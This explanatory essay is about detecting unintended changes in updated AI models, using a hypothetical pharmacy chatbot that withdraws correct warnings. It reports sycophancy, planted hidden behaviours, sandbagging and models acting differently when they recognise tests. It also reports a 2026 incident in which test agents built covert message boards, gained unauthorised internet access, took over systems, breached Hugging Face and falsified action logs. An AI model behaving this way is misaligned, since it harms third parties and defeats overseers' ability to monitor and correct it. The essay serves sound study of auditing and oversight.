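A developer can test a model's behavior instead of relying on what the model reports about itself. Before releasing the pharmacy's update, the developer could have simulated disputes with customers and counted how often each version withdrew a correct warning. But it would have run this test only if someone had thought of disputes. Otherwise, it could have found the change only by chance or through a wider audit for unintended tendencies.

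### What random tests can find

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of all conversations, and testers sample n conversations at random. The chance that they never see it is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 tests miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it once, the testers need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

which is about 30,000 conversations. By the same formula, 1,000 tests without a single case rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. If a million people then use the model, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will affect about 100 of them.

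Seeing a behaviour once does not show that it has become more common. In the pharmacy, customers dispute a correct warning in 1 conversation out of 200. The old version of the model gives in to 4% of these disputes, and the updated version gives in to 22%. In 1,000 random conversations, testers have a 67% chance of seeing the new version withdraw a correct warning at least once, but an 18% chance of seeing the old version do so.

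Testers need 13 staged disputes for a 95% chance of seeing the new version withdraw a warning, compared with about 2,700 random conversations. But this works only if they know which condition to stage. A tester who runs 100 conversations with rude customers learns nothing about how the new version responds to customers who politely disagree. Running 13 conversations for every combination of ten subjects, ten kinds of customer and ten languages takes 13,000 conversations and may still miss the condition that matters.

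### Searching for a hidden behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can have an AI agent search. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on the 56 models later used to test introspection adapters. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as making up citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or deferring to users who are wrong.

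The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is told only that there is a planted behaviour to find. It writes system prompts and messages, reads the answers and follows up. After producing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it makes its ten guesses, which another model judges. The researchers ran 16 investigations of every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tools the agent had | Successful investigations |
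|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many automatic requests to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many answers begun automatically for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, and activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

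With the three best tools, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the answers to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have had the model it was investigating continue a text, it never did.

Tools that read activations sometimes helped. Using ordinary chat, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 investigations. With a tool that lists active internal features, it found the bias in 8, because the list included features related to AI governance. For another model, which faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the tool listed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.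 Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent doesn't draw the right conclusion from it.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had instilled the behaviour. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. On the models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded 87% or 83% of the time, depending on how the models had been trained not to confess. Its overall rate was 58%, so it must have succeeded about 31% of the time on the models trained on demonstrations. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

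An accidental side effect of fine-tuning on friendly conversations is more like the demonstrations, because no document describes it, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to the pharmacy case. Nobody trained the pharmacy's model to hide anything, which should make an audit easier. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find than those planted by narrow fine-tuning.

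The planted behaviour closest to the pharmacy's problem was deferring to users who are wrong. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 investigations with ordinary chat, and in 41 with summaries from Petri, which holds longer conversations based on 106 prepared instructions. Petri probably helped because this behaviour often takes several exchanges to appear, as a withdrawn warning does. But the summaries also drew the agent away from other leads. It identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations without them and in 37 with them.

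Audits do find real problems. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which search with a lot of computing power, caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records without telling the user.

### False alarms

Every AuditBench model had something to find, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would accuse an ordinary model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that included innocent models. One team prepared two models that sandbagged, or underperformed, on some tests and three that did not. Any of the five could also have odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had a combined 160 hours to identify which models sandbagged.

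The team classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, mainly because those models' harmless habits looked suspicious in transcripts. They also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the team had no good way to tell when to trust them.

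In a second round, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on it, which exposed the one they had missed. However, the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than guessing would do on average.

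Training on correct examples was therefore a more reliable way to remove sandbagging than to detect it. That may be enough for a developer who only wants full performance, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now. They caution that sandbagging planted for an experiment may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises in other ways. They also could not estimate error rates, because the study had only one team of testers and ten models, including those in a practice game.

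The testers' baseline was a weaker model that they knew to be benign. A developer checking an update can compare it with the version it will replace, which is a much better baseline.

### Comparing the new version with the old

Giving both versions the same conversations supplies the missing baseline, but someone still has to choose the conversations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, try to avoid this by comparing the versions on ordinary web text. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For token v after text x, they compute

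Δᵥ(x) = new version's score − old version's score

Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of "chocolate" by 1.5 in a text about a council meeting. The word becomes about 4.5 times as likely (e^1.5), say from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 22,000. Nobody reading the model's answers would notice this, but subtracting the old scores from the new ones shows it immediately. This avoids part of the sampling problem, because the testers don't have to wait for the model to write the word.

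Kocher and colleagues suggest running both versions of the model on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. The tokens that appear on the most lists serve as a fingerprint of the fine-tuning.

They tried this on a model with 52 planted habits, similar to the one in which an introspection adapter had revealed 16. The fingerprint contained words related to at least a third of the 52 habits. One word was "chocolate", which matched a planted claim that recipes with chocolate score higher. In other experiments, an AI agent given the fingerprint identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than an agent given the results of an earlier activation-based method.

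The researchers could match "chocolate" to a habit because they had the list of habits, but an auditor would have only the word as a clue and would still have to find out what the model does with chocolate. The words that appear also depend on the choice of text. Colour words appeared only with Spanish or multilingual texts, because the habit behind them concerned answers in Spanish.

The pharmacy's change would be harder to recognise because it isn't tied to a particular subject. The update may mainly make words of agreement more likely after an objection, and the opening lines of web pages contain few objections. Stored conversations with customers would probably work better. Diff Mining doesn't need the weights or activations, but it needs the scores from both versions, and both versions must split text into tokens in the same way. The developer has these scores, but a pharmacy chain that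 buys access to the model would normally see only its answers.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compare how easily models learn a behaviour. They fine-tune a copy of the model on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect, but let only a small random share q of the trainable numbers change. If the model already has the tendency in some situations, a small adjustment may be enough to spread it to others. They measure

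R = (behaviour score after training a share q) / (behaviour score after training everything)

An R near 1 means that the limited training worked almost as well as full training. The share of the model's numbers that can change has to be small, because if all of them can change, the model learns the behaviour whether or not it had the tendency. If too few can change, it learns nothing.

They first made five small models that each misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, endorsed users' faulty reasoning. Ten existing methods for drawing out hidden behaviour failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. Fine-tuning that could change only a limited share of a model's weights distinguished all five from their controls, and in most cases it worked best when that share was 3% to 10%.

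The method also separated seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they came from, in effect comparing new versions with the old one. It did so even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. In a test on a behaviour nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B learned to claim falsely that it had run a program much more easily than it learned to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the numbers trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two. An earlier large search had found prompts that made this model fabricate results, but none for the other two behaviours.

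Limited fine-tuning needs access to the weights, or a fine-tuning service adapted for the purpose. It also needs examples of the suspected behaviour and other models or behaviours for comparison. If the developer already suspected that the pharmacy's model gave in when customers disputed warnings, staging 100 disputes would be simpler. Limited fine-tuning is more useful when testers can name a behaviour but do not know what triggers it, though it does not reveal the trigger.

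Kane and colleagues mostly compared models that had a behaviour with models not known to have it, but the pharmacy would need to distinguish a stronger tendency from a weaker one. They have not established how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

### What a readable description leaves out

Testers could also read the new version's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which describes them in English and is scored on how well they can be rebuilt from the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld doubt such descriptions. Suppose the autoencoder describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the part about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and a false account of the activation's purpose could replace it without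 lowering the score much.

In an experiment that supports this point, the method's inventors removed single claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations became. Removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right activation, not truth. They add that the rate of invented details did not fall during training, and that the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing or intending.

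The descriptions are also incomplete. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, and each autoencoder reads only one layer.

The method's inventors recommend looking for recurring themes and then checking them another way. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best for ordinary behaviour, where testers can change an activation and see what happens. Testers can confirm that a model has a hidden aim only if they already know what the aim is, which they don't outside an experiment.

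The same difficulty arises when researchers use the descriptions to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested. The descriptions mention tests less often when researchers make a prompt more realistic, so something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. It could be a belief about being in a test, or a reaction to artificial wording or the format of exam questions, which would also weaken as prompts became more realistic.

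### When a model recognises a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test evaluation awareness. It matters here because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the measured rate then depends on how often it does so:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

In this formula, a is the share of test conversations that the model recognises as tests, r₁ is its rate of the behaviour in those conversations, and r₂ is its rate in the others. Suppose the pharmacy's new version gives in to 22% of customers it takes to be real but only 2% of those it takes to be testers, and that it recognises 80% of the staged disputes. The developer measures 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 22% = 6%. If the old version never recognised a test and gave in 4% of the time, the rate with customers the model takes to be real has risen by 18 points, but the developer measures a rise of only 2 points.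 A developer who ran enough conversations to detect that rise would still badly underestimate the change.

Some evidence suggests that newer versions of a model can react more strongly than older ones to being told they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt also stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one staged task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

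Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, that compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 23% of real ones.

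The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

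*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the latest figures from a developer's system card, the document published with a new model. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, evaluation awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from the company's automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internals, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. The percentages count transcripts that score 6 or more.

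cheema's main complaint is that the card says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't correct the audit's results. In terms of the formula, the card gives a rough idea of a but not of the difference between r₁ and r₂. Šekrst and Geld's doubt about reading a belief from activations may apply to the 43% as well, depending on the tools.

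The true share could also be higher. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

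Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, and Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts. OpenAI warns that this has limits, according to Infobae. A setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and models can recognize even a test built from real conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent. A pharmacy chat is easier to reproduce because it may involve no tools. The developer or the pharmacy chain could cut stored conversations off where a customer disputes a warning and have both versions of the model write the next reply.

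## How monitoring in use misses a change

If tests before release miss a changed disposition, someone may still notice it once people are using the model. In the pharmacy case, nobody did for two weeks. A monitor is a person or program that watches a model's outputs, actions or written reasoning during use. Even a good monitor helps only if its warning reaches someone who can act on it.

### From behaviour to action

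A warning has to get through five steps. The system records the behaviour, a monitor reads the record, the monitor raises an alarm, a person understands what the alarm means, and someone with authority acts. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities that each step works once the earlier ones have worked, then

P(action) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each step works 90% of the time, the product is 0.59, so about four warnings in ten lead to nothing. Improving one step to 99% raises the product only to 0.65, and if one step is missing, no warning leads to action, however well the other steps work.

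The pharmacy chain could fail at any of these steps. It might not keep the conversations, or nobody might read them. A program might search them for complaints and miss the man with the warfarin, because he was happy with his answer. A reviewer might see the withdrawn warning and take it for a one-off mistake. The pharmacist might recognise the pattern and still have to persuade head office to switch the service off.

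A change is harder to see than a single bad answer, because the old version also sometimes withdrew correct warnings. Suppose the chain handles 10,000 conversations a week, of which 50 include a disputed warning. The old version gave in about twice a week, and the new one gives in 11 times. Each of the 11 looks like a fault that staff already knew about, and only a weekly count would show the change. A single shop with 200 conversations a week would struggle to see it even with a count, because it would expect one withdrawn warning every 25 weeks before the update and one every four or five weeks afterwards.

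### How false alarms hide true ones

Counting requires a monitor that can tell bad sessions from good ones, which is difficult when the bad ones are rare. Imagine a million sessions, 10 of which contain a serious failure. The monitor catches 99% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the good ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is true. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 168 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. A reviewer who has just dismissed 60 in a row will probably give the next one less attention.

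Catching every bad session would hardly help, since it would add only a tenth of a true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A second monitor that rechecks the flagged sessions could provide part of this improvement. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, 9 true and 20 false alarms remain. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and they may well flag the same innocent sessions.

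False alarms can also hide a change. Suppose an update makes the failure five times as common, so that 50 sessions in a million are bad. The total number of alarms rises from about 1,010 to about 1,050. Two counts of that size typically differ by about 45 through chance, so the rise wouldn't stand out to someone watching the total.

OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents seems to raise fewer false alarms than the invented one. According to IT Brief UK, it reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most about 1 per 10,000 sessions. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by staff, and no real session triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, so this is little evidence about failures that both missed.

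### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Like the pharmacy's update, this one unintentionally made a model agree too readily.

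Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its offline tests, which use prepared questions and no real users, generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one and compare their reactions. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

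None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy. According to Interconnects, such trials measure how long people use the model and whether they give it a thumbs up or down. People often enjoy agreement, so a more sycophantic model can score better on both.

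FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". After the release, the warning came from the public. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a temporary fix, and the next day it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI acted quickly, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even three days could have exposed many of them.

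The software developer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials outweigh the testers' impressions. This criticism is partly fair, but "slightly off" is a weak warning sign. Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. A company would therefore release very few models if it held back every one that somebody found odd.

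Monitoring failed first, because nothing in the release process measured how readily the model agreed. The people deciding on the release then heard about the testers' unease, but only as a vague impression, and the numbers they had were favourable. Someone could have tested that impression by staging 100 disagreements with each version and counting how often it gave in.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

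In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards to see what the agents could do. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

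| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal service, which became an improvised message board | The report mentions no sighting |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service | A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the run and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
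| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the service fail | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down, then rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | After tests resumed, agents reached the internet again and set up a new board | The report mentions no alarm |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had connected OpenAI's agents with the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
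| 19–21 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alarm on 19 July led staff to stop the tests. They found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day |

Monitoring failed at several points. In late May, a warning reached one team but went no further. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew at that point. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or see why it mattered.

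On 27 June, the alarm worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, but the run continued. OpenAI does not explain why. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so hostile activity could look like the test working as intended.

On 5 July, people with authority acted quickly, but they treated the problem as a flaw in the service. They repaired the flaw and removed the credentials that agents had been sharing. This changed the agents' working conditions but not their disposition. Agents were on the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming.

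The delay may also have strengthened the disposition. The research agents that built the second board had trained during the weeks when the first one existed. OpenAI says that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting parts of their environment that it had not meant them to use. It later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that such behaviour had become more common over time. Unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A monitor that tracked only the total number of unauthorised messages would have missed that change.

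From 8 to 13 July, monitoring failed at the second step. The agents' actions and reasoning were recorded, but nobody was reading them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company already used monitors to read agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

Rarity does not explain this failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them used the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. If there were 50,000 agents, the hypothetical monitor in the earlier example would have raised roughly 1,190 true alarms about users of the board and only 50 false ones.

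Watching the public product would probably not have helped either, because the behaviour depended heavily on the conditions. OpenAI later found that its production setup for ChatGPT, including the system prompt, can make agents taking ExploitGym more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Impossible tasks seem to have made agents more likely to do so. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

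The company's technical report says that some of the early signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post published the same day says they "should have".

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, wherever its models are connected to tools. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's behavior.

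In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The design is still good because the experimenter knows what changed the answer.

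The evidence from the 2026 incident is more encouraging. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but served the goal. OpenAI says its models reasoned very openly about trying to deceive the automated grader. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, even though a grader with the full record could have read that too. OpenAI has also reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, based on a set of tests called CoT-Control.

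In this incident, the written reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the record of actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, because agents had been testing ways to fake their actions. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if the investigators worked from different logs.

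These results are compatible with the hint experiments. An agent that plans an attack over several days has to work out many steps and probably needs written reasoning to do so, whereas a hint can change a short answer without the model having to write about it. Reading the reasoning of agents that misbehaved also provides weaker evidence than the hint experiments, because it cannot reveal influences the agents did not write down.

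Giving in to a customer is more like following a hint. The pharmacy's model might write that the man has tolerated both drugs for years, which sounds like a medical judgement even though his insistence changed the answer. A monitor that relied on this reasoning would raise no alarm. It should instead check whether the customer disputed a correct warning and whether the warning was still there at the end.

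### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The dates make this plausible, because the agents' second message board started on the afternoon of 8 July, about two and a half days before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours.

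OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour when reviewing past runs. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the new system. With 50,000 agents and the invented monitor's error rate, the first true alarm would have come among about 50 false ones, and the true alarms would have stood out only once more agents had joined.

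The claim also covers only whether the system would have paged people, not what they would have done next. On 27 June an alarm did reach people, and they let the run continue. OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule might have mattered more on 27 June than a better monitor. But it depends on false alarms being rare, because a team that keeps having to pause harmless runs will be tempted to dismiss alarms too quickly. Even if the claim is right, a day or so is short compared with the six weeks between the first sighting in late May and the attack.

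Outsiders have checked only part of this. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid but with free use of its models for the analysis. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. To see how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is good evidence for their account of how many agents took part and how they worked together.

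The investigators were less sure about the agents' motives and the details of what happened. The transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they relied on other agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These readers made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also could not run the research model that had led the attack. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents, which makes it harder for others to recreate the conditions.

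OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and could remove information that was not public. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions from an earlier post by the investigators. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. Almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the first sighting in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. They say they were aware while drafting that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. The account of what staff saw in May and decided in June therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements, as does the claim of a day's warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning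 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, so more documents may come out.

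## Can the system itself be held responsible?

The man on warfarin took ibuprofen because the pharmacy's model generated a reply agreeing that he could. The developer, the chain and the pharmacist may each have an excuse, since none of them knew the model had changed, and this makes it tempting to blame the model itself. The question of whether a machine can be held responsible is older than language models, and much of the discussion starts from a short argument about machines that learn.

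### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary objects. A manual, or common knowledge, tells people what an object will do, and this gives them control over it. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

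1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
3. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, knows things the operator doesn't, or does a job for which no expert is available.
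4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes from the first three premises that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm these machines do. The fourth premise means that the problem will not go away. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since leaving the factory.

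The second premise does not fit the pharmacy, because its model did not learn from customers. The developer changed the weights on a date it chose and could compare both versions.

Matthias also seems to ask for too much foresight. He says in a footnote that statistics about how well most lifts perform do not help settle responsibility, because they cannot rule out an error. But we expect a drug company to know how often bad reactions happen, even though it cannot predict which patients will have them. The developer could not have foreseen the conversation about warfarin, but it could have found that the model now gave in far more often. Matthias's argument is stronger for a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations under conditions nobody thought to test.

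Some philosophers think that responsibility gaps are real but acceptable. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this view from Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone involved took reasonable care. Society accepts that nobody is to blame if the risk was as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what reasonable care is. Engineers have standards for bridges, but people disagree about whether anyone can set similar standards for AI.

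### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The table applies their distinctions to the model's false answer that nothing had changed.

| Gap | What is missing | Effect of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | Gives the pharmacist an excuse, if it was reasonable to trust the model |
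| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | Leaves her unable to tell the man why he got bad advice |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Little for a private chain, but a public health service would have the same difficulty |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to act on it | Takes away her reason to test the new version |

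The false answer probably undermines active responsibility most, because it comes before the harm, when she could still have prevented it. The answer does little to reduce her culpability once it is common knowledge that a model's reports about its own past are weak evidence.

A missing report does less damage than a false one. If the model had reported that it could not determine whether it had changed, the pharmacist still could not have explained the advice, but she would have had a reason to check old conversations or call the developer.

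Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that gaps in culpability existed before AI, because large organisations divide decisions among so many people that no single person seems to be at fault. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. In the pharmacy, the problem was mostly a lack of knowledge, since the developer could have restored the old version if it had known about the change.

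### Three ways of being responsible

Macnamara's *Holding others responsible* quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who describes responsibility as a relation with three parts, in which someone is responsible to others for something. If the pharmacy's model were responsible for the bad advice, it would be responsible to the man in hospital, so we also need to ask what he could demand from it.

David Shoemaker separates three kinds of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). An act is attributable to an agent if it expresses the agent's character. The agent is answerable if it can defend the judgement behind the act with its own reasons. It is accountable if others can fairly resent or sanction it for how little regard it showed them. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, an agent can be responsible in one sense but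 not another. For instance, a four-year-old who keeps snatching toys may be greedy without being able to say why she does it.

Smith (2012) replied to Shoemaker by defending a unified account of responsibility. If she is right, an agent cannot be responsible in one sense and not in the others. Shoemaker's distinctions are still useful here, because a model does much better on some of these tests than on others.

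**Attributability.** If the update added withdrawals without preventing any, about 82% of the new version's withdrawals (18 of the 22 in every 100 disputes) would not have happened with the old version. The bad advice is therefore probably due to the model's new disposition, and establishing this doesn't require asking the model.

However, a rate falls short of a character. The developer's training produced it, and the chain could change it with a line in the system prompt. People do not choose their upbringing either, but they have some say in what they later become, and the pharmacy's model has none. Porter, in a thesis on unforeseen harm from autonomous systems, traces attributability to the people who decided to delegate the task. Both views may be correct, since the withdrawn warning can show something about the model and the chain that let it give medical advice.

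Self-knowledge matters most for answerability. A model can always produce a reason, but an answer in Shoemaker's sense has to give the considerations that actually led to the act. When Lindsey planted a word in a model's reply along with the matching activations, the model described the word as its own and gave a made-up reason for it. Blandfort and Pawar's models gave self-descriptions that fitted other AI assistants almost as well. A bank clerk who recited the bank's brochure when asked why she had refused a loan would not have answered for her decision.

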